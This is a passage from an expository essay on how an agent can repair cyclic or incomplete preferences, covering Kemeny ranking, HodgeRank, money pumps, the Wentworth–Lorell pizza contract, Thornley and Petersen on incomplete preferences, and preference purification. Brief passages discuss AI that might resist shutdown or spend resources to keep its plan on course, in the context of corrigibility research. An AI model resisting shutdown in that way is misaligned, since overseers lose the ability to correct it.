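| A, B, C | C over A | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 1 | 4 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 2 | 3 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 2 | 5 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 2 | 6 |

The first three rankings tie if we count reversals, but the ranking A, B, C is best if we add up the strength of the reversed preferences, because it reverses only the weakest one.

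Hansson's model can give a different answer. Suppose the flat-hunter had always ranked the flats A, B, C and has only just come to prefer C to A. A revision has to keep the new preference, however weak, which rules out the ranking A, B, C. The rankings C, A, B and B, C, A are then tied. If strength breaks the tie, the flat-hunter ends up with C, A, B.

When the strengths are numbers of votes, the cheapest-reversal rule is the same as Kemeny's rule from voting theory, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that the voters could be the criteria one person uses, such as rent, area and journey time. Finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard. We can check every ranking of three flats by hand, but twenty flats have more than two quintillion possible rankings.

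Economists have a similar rule for cases where they can observe only what someone chooses. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) take a candidate ranking and, for each choice, count the available options that rank above the one the person picked. Each of these would have to swap places with the chosen option to make the choice consistent with the ranking. The ranking with the lowest average number of swaps per choice is the best estimate of what the person prefers, and that average is the swaps index. If the flat-hunter chose A over B four times, B over C twice and C over A once, the best ranking is A, B, C and the index is 1/7.

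Counting swaps has an advantage when there are more than two options. Suppose someone nearly always picks the best of ten wines but slips once. The slip counts as one swap if they picked the second-best wine and nine if they picked the worst. An older measure by Houtman and Maks, which is based on the smallest set of choices to throw out to make the rest consistent, treats both slips alike.

Apesteguia and Ballester also argue that this rule finds the right ranking. Suppose the person has a true ranking and makes mistakes, but for any two options, they choose the better one more often than the worse one across all the occasions when both are available. Then the true ranking has the fewest swaps. Several standard models of error satisfy this condition, including ones in which the person sometimes picks an option by accident or slightly misjudges each option's value. Lu and Netzer extend the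 result to shoppers who can buy any quantity of each good, and find that it holds for some models and fails for others. It can fail, for example, if people don't notice all their options. If the best flat appears only on an obscure website, the flat-hunter will seldom choose it, and the rule may rank it too low.

The argument's assumption doesn't hold for the flat-hunter, which chose A over B more often than the reverse, and likewise B over C and C over A. No ranking can put the more frequently chosen flat first in all three pairs, so no ranking meets the condition. With only seven choices, this could be due to chance. But if the flat-hunter kept choosing in the same proportions for years, the theorem would give us no reason to believe that its true ranking was A, B, C. The method is designed for an agent that has consistent preferences but expresses them badly, and the flat-hunter's goals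 conflict.

### Fitting scores to the preferences

Jiang and colleagues use strength differently, in a method known as HodgeRank. They give each option a score, and choose the scores so that the differences between them match the stated strengths as closely as possible. For the three flats, this means minimising

(s_A − s_B − 4)² + (s_B − s_C − 2)² + (s_C − s_A − 1)².

The three differences between scores always add up to zero, because going round the circle brings us back to the flat we started with. The strengths add up to 7, so no scores can fit them perfectly. When every pair has been compared and all comparisons have equal weight, the best score for each option is the sum of its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of options:

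- s_A = (4 − 1)/3 = 1
- s_B = (2 − 4)/3 = −2/3
- s_C = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

The ranking is therefore A, C, B. This reverses two of the flat-hunter's three preferences, with a total strength of 3, although reversing just one preference of strength 1 would have made them consistent.

This is because least squares also uses indirect evidence. In a direct comparison, the flat-hunter prefers B to C by 2. But the flat-hunter also prefers C to A by 1 and A to B by 4, which suggests that C is better than B by 5. Least squares gives the direct comparison twice the weight of the indirect one, so C scores higher than B by (5 − 2 × 2)/3, or 1/3.

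As a result, how B compares with C under least squares depends on how badly B does against A. If the flat-hunter preferred A to B with strength 2 instead of 4, least squares would give A, B, C. The cheapest-reversal rule would give the same ranking as before, because C over A would still be the weakest preference. And if someone else rented A, the flat-hunter would be left with its direct preference for B over C. Least squares lets a strong dislike of B's rent count against B in a comparison with C, while the cheapest-reversal rule does not, and whether it should count is a substantive question.

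The method also shows how much of the original preferences the ranking leaves out.

| Comparison | Stated strength | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 5/3 | 7/3 |
| B over C | 2 | −1/3 | 7/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

The middle column is perfectly consistent, and the last column is a pure cycle in which each flat beats the next by the same amount. Jiang and colleagues prove that any set of pairwise strengths splits in this way into a part that fits a ranking and a cyclic part. They use the size of the cyclic part to measure how far to trust the ranking. Here the squared strengths add up to 21, and the cyclic part accounts for 49/3 of that, or seven ninths. By this standard, the flat-hunter shouldn't trust the ranking A, C, B very much. If all three preferences were equally strong, every score would be zero and the preferences would be entirely cyclic.

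Jiang and colleagues treat the cyclic part as more than noise, because conflicting criteria can produce a cycle without any mistake. With more options, it can help to locate the cycles. In their example, a group of gourmets may have cyclic preferences among caviar, foie gras and truffles, and also among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, while nearly all of them prefer any of the first three foods to any of the last three. We can then rely on the ranking between the two sets of foods and leave the order within each set open.

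Even squaring the errors affects the result. Jiang and colleagues also discuss minimising the sum of the absolute errors, which makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme judgments. For the three flats, this method doesn't favour any ranking. The smallest possible total error is 7, and scores can achieve it under any of the six rankings or with all three flats tied.

### What the rules take for granted

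From the same three preferences, the minimum-reversal rule gives A, B, C and least squares gives A, C, B, while a revision that favours the newest preference can give C, A, B. All three rankings are consistent, and they use the same information about the flat-hunter except for the date of one preference. So the results differ because each rule adds its own premise to the data and the requirement of consistency.

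Hansson's revision gives priority to the newest preference. This is reasonable if the flat-hunter has just tried out both journeys to work and learned something, but less so if the new preference is a reaction to ten minutes in a traffic jam this morning and will soon fade.

The cheapest-reversal rule assumes that an agent should give up a weak preference before a strong one. But a preference may be strong because of habit or craving. A smoker may prefer a cigarette now far more strongly than they prefer good health over smoking, and many smokers would still say that the craving should give way. An observer also has to decide how to measure strength. They could look at how often the flat-hunter chooses A over B, how much it would pay for A or how upset it would be to lose A, and these measures may give different answers. The frequency of a choice may only reflect how often the situation comes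 up. Apesteguia and Ballester weight each choice by its relative frequency in the data, so if an agent faces one decision every day and another once a year, its fitted ranking will mostly reflect the daily one.

Least squares requires a stronger assumption because it adds strengths together. For three flats in a cycle, the cheapest-reversal rule depends only on which preference is weakest. Least squares requires the strengths to be distances on a single scale, so that 1 for a shorter journey plus 4 for a lower rent makes 5. If the strength of B over C were 3 instead of 2, the ranking would change to A, B, C, even though the three strengths would stay in the same order. The flat-hunter has no such scale, so an observer who puts rent, space and time on one is supplying much of what the flat-hunter's preferences lacked, and the flat-hunter may not recognise the result as their own.

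The agent could try to supply the premise itself by deciding which of its preferences it would rather keep. This option is the most appealing because nobody else has to guess what matters to the agent. However, Haret and Wallner's method works only if the agent consistently ranks its preferences by how firmly it holds them, and nothing guarantees that it does. The flat-hunter might sooner give up its preference about rent than the one about space, the one about space than the one about the journey, and the one about the journey than the one about rent. Its ranking of its preferences would then be inconsistent too.

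## Can an agent fill the gaps in its preferences and keep the rest?

To repair a cycle, an agent has to give up at least one preference, and someone has to decide which. A gap looks easier to repair, because the agent can add the missing preference and keep all the others. This kind of repair is called a completion. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) cites the exact condition for a completion to exist, which comes from Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura. An agent can extend its preferences to a complete and transitive ranking if and only if it has no cycle of options in which it likes each at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. The flat-hunter fails this test, but many agents with gaps pass it.

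### How a gap differs from indifference

Suppose a tenant can't decide between a flat by the river and a flat by the park at the same rent. Taking €10 off the rent of the river flat would settle the matter if she were indifferent, but it may not if she has a gap in her preferences. She would still certainly rather have the river flat with the discount than without it.

Gustafsson uses this insensitivity to small changes to define a gap, stipulating that a gap survives at least some small worsening of one of the options. Without this condition, it is hard to find any practical difference between gaps and indifference. If we took an agent with consistent preferences and merely relabelled all its indifference as gaps, it would be no easier to exploit than before. Gustafsson also assumes that a rational agent's gap would survive a small worsening of the other option, because whatever makes the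 comparison perplexing should affect both options equally.

The test isn't conclusive. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the conditions of rationality under which small changes reveal a gap. Instead of attributing a gap to the tenant, we could describe her as indifferent between the park flat and the river flat, with or without the discount. Her preferences would then be complete but violate transitivity. This makes little difference to Gustafsson, who thinks the same money pump works on indifference that persists despite small changes.

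### A money pump for gaps

Suppose the tenant lives by the river. The landlord offers her a free move to the park flat, then a move back for €20. She doesn't prefer the river flat to the park flat, so she may accept the first offer. Nor does she prefer keeping the park flat to paying €20 for the river flat, so she may accept the second and end up where she started, €20 poorer. But she could also have refused either offer without acting against any of her preferences, so this money pump doesn't force her to lose money.

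Gustafsson has another pump that does force her, if we accept one more assumption. The landlord announces up to four offers in advance, and the series ends if she accepts one. The table is again easiest to read from the bottom up.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the river flat and pays €20 | Accepts, because refusing might cost her €40 and can't lead to anything she prefers |
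| 2 | She keeps the river flat and pays €40 | Might do either, because she has a gap between this and the park flat |
| 3 | She moves to the park flat for free | Accepts, because refusing might lead to the park flat less €20 and can't lead to anything she prefers |
| 4 | She moves to the park flat and pays €20 | Might do either, because she has a gap between this and the river flat |

She pays €20 to keep a flat she could have kept for free by refusing all four offers. The extra assumption is a principle of precaution. You should take what you can have now if waiting might leave you with a worse version of it and can't leave you with anything you prefer to it. Gustafsson acknowledges that this seems less plausible if you are sure you wouldn't choose the worse version. The tenant may well be sure, because she only has to refuse offer 4 and nothing in her preferences prevents her from doing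 so.

This argument matters because Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for the rest of transitivity. If gaps are rational, his case against cycles is unaffected, since it doesn't assume completeness. But he would need new arguments against milder violations of transitivity, such as preferring three lumps of sugar to one while being indifferent between one and two and between two and three.

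### The pizza contract

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, used to think that gaps in an agent's preferences were harmless. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he compared an agent with gaps to a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. If one member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever pizza it has. The committee never pays for a series of trades that brings it back to where it started. Wentworth argued that a committee like this, with enough members, can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles.

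He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by those preferences if it fills the gaps. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

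John and David get three chances to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. They can't treat these gaps as ties, because anchovy would then have the same value as both mushroom and pepperoni, although they prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

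The vetoes leave both John and David worse off than they could be. Suppose John allowed a switch from mushroom to anchovy on some evenings, and David allowed a switch from anchovy to pepperoni on equally many others. They would eat anchovy as often as before, but they would sometimes have pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. So they could sign a contract to give up their vetoes before the offers begin. Their joint ranking, from best to worst, would be sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

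This may not work if one kind of swap is much more common than the other. Suppose that out of forty evenings, John and David expect ten on which they have mushroom and get a final offer of anchovy, and thirty on which they have anchovy and get a final offer of pepperoni. The table shows how many evenings they expect to end with each topping, and the total value of those evenings to them.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
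|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 10 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 10 | 30 | 90 | 100 |
| John gives his up, and David has a one-in-three chance of giving his up | 0 | 30 | 10 | 110 | 60 |

David would be worse off if he gave up his veto outright, so Wentworth and Lorell have him draw lots when the contract is signed, with a one-in-three chance of losing the veto for good. On average, the number of anchovy evenings stays at thirty, ten mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, and both parties gain.

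The same trick works whenever an agent ranks two options against each other but has a gap between each of them and a third. Raising the probability that the agent swaps mushroom for anchovy makes it end up with anchovy more often, and raising the probability that it swaps anchovy for pepperoni makes it end up with anchovy less often. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities leaves the frequency of anchovy unchanged. Once the agent has no gaps of this kind, a utility function fits its preferences if any remaining gaps count as ties. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has reason, by its own preferences, to commit to filling them or to rewrite itself so that it does.

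They concede some problems. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, because each vetoes any swap to a topping he likes less, even if it could lead to a better one later. This mismatch makes more sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance. If the two men do plan ahead while trading, they should care about how a pizza tastes and also what they can trade it for, which changes over time. A mushroom pizza is worth more while vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for it than when the evening is nearly over. The contract would then need to replace the fixed ranking with a policy that adapts to events.

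John and David must also have similar beliefs about the offers. If David expected thirty chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni but John expected only six, John would want David to give up his veto with a probability of at least 5/6, and David would accept at most 2/3. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might overcome such disagreements, but they don't work out how.

### Keeping the gaps without the losses

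The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule, which an agent with gaps doesn't have to follow. Earlier in 2023, he had criticised writers on AI safety for claiming that "coherence theorems" show that agents risk needless losses unless they maximise expected utility. He pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses, and that the theorems about guaranteed betting losses constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Money-pump arguments concern both preferences and losses, but they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses, and an agent with gaps can choose differently.

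Thornley suggests that the agent should never pick an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If the tenant has left the river flat for the park flat, this policy forbids her to pay €20 to go back. It also protects her from the series of four offers. By offer 4 she has turned down a free move to the park flat, so she won't pay €20 for the same move. She can therefore refuse offer 3 knowing that she will keep the river flat, and she doesn't need to take precautions at offer 1. She ends up with one of the two flats and pays nothing.

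If she knows the offers in advance and her strict preferences are transitive, the policy never makes her act against a preference. To do that, it would have to rule out the park flat because she had turned down something better, and leave her only an option she liked less than the park flat. By transitivity, both would then be worse than the option she had turned down, and she would have foreseen this and not turned it down.

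Foresight also helps John and David. If they have mushroom and know that accepting anchovy will bring an offer of pepperoni, they can accept anchovy and then either keep it or swap it for pepperoni, without filling any gaps. If they don't know about the later offer, they may miss out on pepperoni. Thornley argues that this gives them no reason to change their preferences, since they don't know what they missed. He compares missing out in this way to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

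In the remaining case, where the designer is far-sighted and the agent is short-sighted, Thornley accepts that the designer may gain by filling the agent's gaps, but only if some losses are more likely than others. Suppose the agent has a 50 per cent chance of missing a better version of A if it picks A, and the same chance of missing a better version of B if it picks B. If it picks A with probability p, its chance of a loss is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always 0.5, so the designer gains nothing by giving it a preference for either.

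Gustafsson replied that Thornley's policy is a form of resolute choice. Once the tenant is in the park flat, he argues, she can no longer have the river flat for free, so the fact that she once could is no reason to refuse to pay €20 for it. He adds that a wish to avoid money pumps can't justify the policy by itself, because she could also avoid them by completing her preferences. He is right, but the wish can't by itself justify completing her preferences either, because she could also avoid money pumps by following the policy. Resolute choice is also much easier to accept here than when preferences are cyclic. The resolute flat-hunter had to turn down flat C despite strictly preferring it to its current flat, whereas the tenant only has to let her past choices settle a matter on which she has no preference.

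### What Petersen proves

Petersen turned the idea that gaps needn't cause losses into a series of theorems. They build on a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which also argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Under Bradley's rule, the agent discards every option it likes less than some other option, then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may choose any of the rest.

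Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. At each step, the agent finds the acceptable plans among those it can still carry out. It then picks one of these, ruling out any that it previously liked less than another acceptable plan. The rule only chooses between plans that are already acceptable, so the agent never acts against a preference. Petersen proves that an agent that follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether it chooses afresh at each step or works backwards from the end. The result also holds under uncertainty, provided that, for an agent that chooses afresh, the probability of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

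The agent still risks gradually completing its preferences in practice, because each choice restricts what it may do later. Petersen calls this trammelling. It doesn't occur if the agent discovers further choices that involve only options it already knew about. It can occur if new options appear, but there is a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they belong to the same class. However many choices the agent faces, its choice will remain arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

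The tenant's options don't fall into such classes. She can't compare the two flats at their normal rents, but if the landlord halved the rent of the river flat, she would take it over the park flat. She can compare the half-price river flat with both flats at their normal rents, so the limit doesn't apply to her. It better fits the AI that Thornley hopes to build, which would have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, and so would have no reason to resist being shut down. His proposal depends on the AI not filling the gaps between futures of different lengths.

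In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the rule just moves all the trammelling to the beginning. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. An example in Petersen's post helps to answer this. A hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay, and if it faced the same choice again it might go to the water. Petersen is right that the mule's values haven't changed. But Wentworth was mainly asking whether an AI would spend resources to keep its plan on course, and for that question it matters less whether the AI has a preference or only behaves as if it had one.

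### Choosing between completions

An agent can therefore avoid losses without filling the gaps in its preferences. It might still want to fill them to make decisions easier, or a designer might fill them for it. This seems unlikely to do much harm to the agent's goals, since it would keep every preference it already had.

However, an agent can usually fill the gaps in more than one way. John and David agree that sausage is best, that cheese is worst and that pepperoni is better than mushroom. If we leave out ties, anchovy can go in three places.

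| Joint ranking | Whose ranking it is | Swap mushroom for anchovy? | Swap anchovy for pepperoni? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | David's | Yes | No |
| Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | Neither's | Yes | Yes |
| Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | John's | No | Yes |

All three rankings keep every preference that John and David share. They differ only in where they place anchovy, which the pair had left open, and two of them just follow one person's preferences. The number of completions grows quickly with more options. Someone who can rank five flats in Leeds and five in Lyon, but can't compare any flat in one city with any flat in the other, could merge the two lists in 252 ways.

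Wentworth and Lorell treat the choice of completion for an agent with many gaps as a bargaining problem, and don't say which one the agent would choose. Even in the pizza example, the result depends on more than what John and David like. The probability in the contract depends on how often they expect each offer. David then draws lots to decide whether he keeps his veto. If he keeps it, the pair will never swap anchovy for pepperoni, and if he loses it, they always will. Two pairs with identical tastes could therefore sign the same contract and behave differently afterward.

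An agent could avoid this choice by keeping all the completions. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes the usual way to do this, which is to represent the agent by a set of utility functions. The agent then prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. But this creates a problem under risk. Suppose the tenant scores flats separately for quiet and for company, and doesn't trade one off against the other. The park flat scores 3 and 0, the river flat 0 and 3, and a third flat 1 and 1. She has no preference between the third flat and either of the others. But a coin toss between the park flat and the river flat has an average score of 1.5 for both quiet and company, so she prefers the toss to the third flat, even though she knows she won't prefer whichever flat she wins to the third one.

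This violates a principle called negative dominance, which allows you to prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both this principle and independence. An agent with complete preferences can satisfy both, which is a reason to fill the gaps that doesn't depend on money pumps, though it doesn't favor any particular way of filling them.

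Whether a completion changes the agent's values depends on why it had the gap. Gustafsson says that completeness doesn't require an agent to have ranked every pair of options in advance, only to have a method for ranking them if it compares them, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. Completion clarifies the tenant's values if she thinks about how she spends her weekends and realises that she would use the park far more than the river, because she has found out something about what she already valued. Unlike a sum, though, the ranking of the two flats may have no correct answer for her to find. Even ranking them alphabetically would make her preferences complete, without clarifying what she already valued.

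Often this hardly matters. Grace's creature, which settled on twelve blue balls for a red one, would probably have been just as content with thirteen. It matters more to someone who must choose between a poor life in a democracy and a comfortable one in a country without political freedom. If they fill the gap by putting money and freedom on a single scale, there may be a salary at which another €10 a month would make them leave the democracy. They would still value both, so they wouldn't have gained or lost either goal. But if part of what they valued was not putting a price on their freedom, they would have given that up, even though filling the gap reversed none of their preferences.

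## When does a repair clarify values, and when does it change them?

Someone who fills a gap by putting a price on their freedom may lose something they valued without reversing a single preference. The flat-hunter, on the other hand, might reverse a preference because it had misread a bus timetable, and lose nothing. So counting the preferences that a repair changes doesn't tell us whether the agent's values have changed. These are more promising signs that a repair is only a clarification:

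- The conflict came from a mistake about the facts, a calculation or the description of an option, and the repair corrects it.
- The agent's preferences about other things survive.
- The agent endorses the repair both before and after making it.
- The agent would have reached the same result if it had come across the relevant considerations in a different order.

### Correcting mistakes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and knows it is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky argues that handing over box A wouldn't really help Fred, who wanted the diamond and would have asked for box B if he had known where it was. When Fred finds out and changes his request, his goal stays the same.

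The flat-hunter could be in Fred's position. It prefers C to A because it believes C is 20 minutes from work and A is 30. Suppose it discovers that it looked up C's bus on the Sunday timetable, and that the weekday bus takes 30 minutes. C is now more expensive and smaller than A and no closer to work, so the agent comes to prefer A to C. This ends the cycle without changing the agent's goals. The mistake also shows which of the three preferences to drop, which transitivity alone could not do.

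Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses two conditions the economist Douglas Bernheim sets for calling a choice a mistake: the person pictured the options in a way that conflicts with the information they had, and they would otherwise have chosen differently. If the bus from C really took 19 minutes, the flat-hunter would have been wrong about the bus but not mistaken in preferring C. On Thoma's reading, a person's desires for particular features, such as low rent, are their ends, and their preferences between whole options are judgments about means. Correcting a mistake of Bernheim's kind changes only the judgment about means.

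Many inconsistencies don't involve any such mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and asked for a selling price valued it at $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so the difference in presentation seems a poor reason for the value to more than double, but this doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. By contrast, when households buy the same energy on a needlessly expensive tariff, the prices show which choice was wrong. When the flat-hunter has the correct timetable, it is more like the students, because every number in its table is right.

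Extra information can also change what an agent wants, as well as correct its mistakes. Thoma imagines that if she knew everything ever published, she might no longer want to read or learn. That wouldn't show that she doesn't want to learn now. So to clarify an agent's values, we should give it the information relevant to its choice rather than ask what it would want if it knew everything.

### What happens to other preferences

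Suppose the flat-hunter ends its cycle by deciding that it prefers A to C. Before the repair, it turned down overtime and paid for taxis to get home by seven. If it still does, it probably still values its evenings and has only decided that the shorter journey isn't worth €50 a month. If it no longer does either, the repair has changed much more than the choice of flat, and the agent may have stopped caring about its evenings.

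This test can give false alarms, because correcting a mistake ought to affect other preferences. If the weekday bus from C takes 30 minutes, the flat-hunter should also reconsider joining the gym next door to C. An agent that left such preferences unchanged would remove one inconsistency but create several others.

The test can also miss a real change. After a few months among ambitious colleagues, the flat-hunter might still take taxis home by seven, but now to get up early and impress its manager. Its preferences between options would look the same, although it had lost one goal and gained another. Whether the agent's values have changed depends on whether its goals survive, and its other preferences are only evidence of that.

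### Endorsement

An agent's approval after a repair is, by itself, weak evidence that the repair only clarified its values, because any sufficiently thorough change of values, like the one Ulysses feared, will leave the agent pleased with it. Approval beforehand is better evidence because it comes from the values that the repair might damage.

However, an agent can also approve of a change of values in advance. Smokers often want to stop wanting cigarettes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he succeeds, he will lose a desire he really had, and he will approve of the change both before and after it. Approval at both times therefore shows that the agent welcomes a repair, but not that the repair is a clarification. An agent that wants to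 protect its goals may care more about whether it welcomes a repair than about whether the repair counts as a clarification.

It also matters when we ask people what they value. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine a man called Joe who cares about his health, his appearance and life's small pleasures. In a cafeteria with a prominent display of cakes, he decides that this is a time for spontaneity and buys one. Later, in front of a mirror, he regrets it. But if he had been unable to afford the cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit instead. We could ask Joe which situation brings out his true self, but his answer might depend on where he was when we asked.

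The flat-hunter has the same difficulty. It might endorse a repair that puts C first while on a crowded bus after work, and one that puts A first when its bank statement arrives. Experiments can partly answer whether people accept such repairs, but even an agent that always accepts one may accept different ones on different days.

### The order of considerations

The flat-hunter ignores differences of €50 and 5 minutes, and it might try to correct this by adding them up over a year. If it starts with rent, it notices that C costs €50 a month more than A, or €600 a year. It comes to prefer A to C and ranks the flats A, B, C. If it starts with travel, it notices that C is 5 minutes closer to work than B, which saves about 37 hours over 220 working days. It comes to prefer C to B and ranks the flats C, A, B.

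Both calculations are correct, and either could seem to correct a mistake. The results differ because the agent stops as soon as it has removed the conflict. Continuing wouldn't necessarily help, because preferring whichever flat is better on more features only reverses the original cycle.

Leonard Savage, who developed a version of expected utility theory, found his own preferences inconsistent when he considered Allais's problem. As Infante and colleagues recount, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble that would probably pay the same but might pay $2,500,000 or nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. He then set aside the lottery tickets that paid the same under either option and asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference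 and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues point out that Savage's new question only gave him a third preference that conflicted with one of the others. They see nothing wrong with his trusting the third preference most, but they see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. He could instead have started from his preference for the 10 per cent chance and concluded that he had been overvaluing certainty.

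If the result of a repair depends on the order in which the agent reflects, the repair probably didn't uncover a preference the agent already had. But the agent's goals may be unchanged. The flat-hunter wants money, space and free evenings whichever calculation it does first, and has only settled how to trade them off. A repair that gives the same result in any order can still change the agent's values. A drug that made the flat-hunter indifferent to everything except rent would always lead it to rank the flats A, C, B, but the flat-hunter would no longer care about guests.

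### Is there a consistent core?

These tests would be easier to apply if inconsistent agents had consistent underlying preferences. Many behavioural economists, who study how people's choices depart from standard theory, proceed as if people have such preferences. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes, a method that the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, judge a decision by whether people would have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

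Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker turned the idea into a procedure. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about risky treatments are inconsistent. The doctor fits a model in which people misweigh probabilities and react more strongly to losses than to gains. She then removes both distortions, which leaves an ordinary utility function, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

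Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They don't think economists believe this literally. But the method works only if everyone has the capacity to reach consistent preferences by reasoning without errors, and they know of no psychological theory that supports this assumption. Joe picks whichever food is at the front of the counter, and psychologists can explain this by how he distributes his attention. The explanation is the same whether he picks cake or fruit, and calling one of the choices an error adds nothing to it. When people make the choices Savage first made, Bleichrodt's procedure treats them as if they had the probabilities wrong, although the experimenter has just told them the probabilities.

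Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he can take whichever is at the front, as he is inclined to, without breaking any rule of reasoning. He might decide to always take the fruit for the sake of consistency, but this wouldn't show that Joe had preferred fruit all along.

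Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a purified preference without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we have good evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. This argument is convincing if the regret is lasting and one-sided. Infante and colleagues answer with the story of Joe and the mirror, which shows that regret can't establish what Joe prefers when it depends on the situation as much as his choice did.

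Defenders of purification can also define Joe's purified preferences without any psychology, as the preferences he would have if he were fully consistent but otherwise as close as possible to how he is now. How he became consistent wouldn't matter, and a friend could have pointed out the conflict. This answers the charge of inventing an inner agent, since it only compares Joe with a consistent version of himself. But several consistent versions may be equally close. Joe could give up his plan to eat cake or his intention to stay healthy, and the flat-hunter could reverse any one of its three preferences.

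Evidence about what is usually good for people could break the tie. Good health usually benefits people, so Joe should kehis intention to stay healthy. If long commutes usually make people miserable, the flat-hunter should perhaps keep its preference for C over A. Breaking ties this way might well lead to better choices, but the deciding evidence didn't come from the agent's own preferences, so we can't assume that the result clarifies what the agent valued.

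Thoma defends a more cautious method, which Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel. They first discard choices that are clearly mistakes. Among the rest, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose the flat-hunter picks A from all three flats. It then never chooses B when A is available, or C when B is available, so A counts as better than B, and B as better than C. But it chooses C when the list has only A and C, and A when the list has all three, so A and C remain unranked. If its pick from the full list varies with the order of the advertisements, all three pairs may remain unranked.

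On Thoma's interpretation, open comparisons show that the person's desires aren't precise enough to settle the matter. An economist who settled it for them would be adding precision that wasn't there. This interpretation fits the flat-hunter better than purification does. The flat-hunter has definite goals but no definite exchange rate between them, and most repairs that would supply one are partly inventions. Such repairs needn't do any harm. Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor may have to tidy up a patient's answers to use them, provided nobody claims the patient had the tidy version in mind all along.

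### Looking at the options more closely

An agent can also clarify its values by thinking about what its options involve. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) examines when this is worthwhile. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that, under standard conditions, free information about the world never lowers an agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem about learning what one values.

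In their model, an agent splits a coarse option into two finer ones. Suppose a tenant's best option is to rent a certain flat, and she gives this a value of 10. She then notices that she could use the spare room as a study or let it to a lodger, and has to work out how much she would value each version. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will arrive at, and q the probability that she would have ended up with the first version if she had just rented the flat. London and Mohseni require the flat's present value, U₀, to satisfy

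U₀ = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂],

where E stands for the average over everything she might conclude. In other words, she doesn't expect reflection to make the flat as a whole seem better or worse. She must also think it possible that the two versions will turn out to differ in value.

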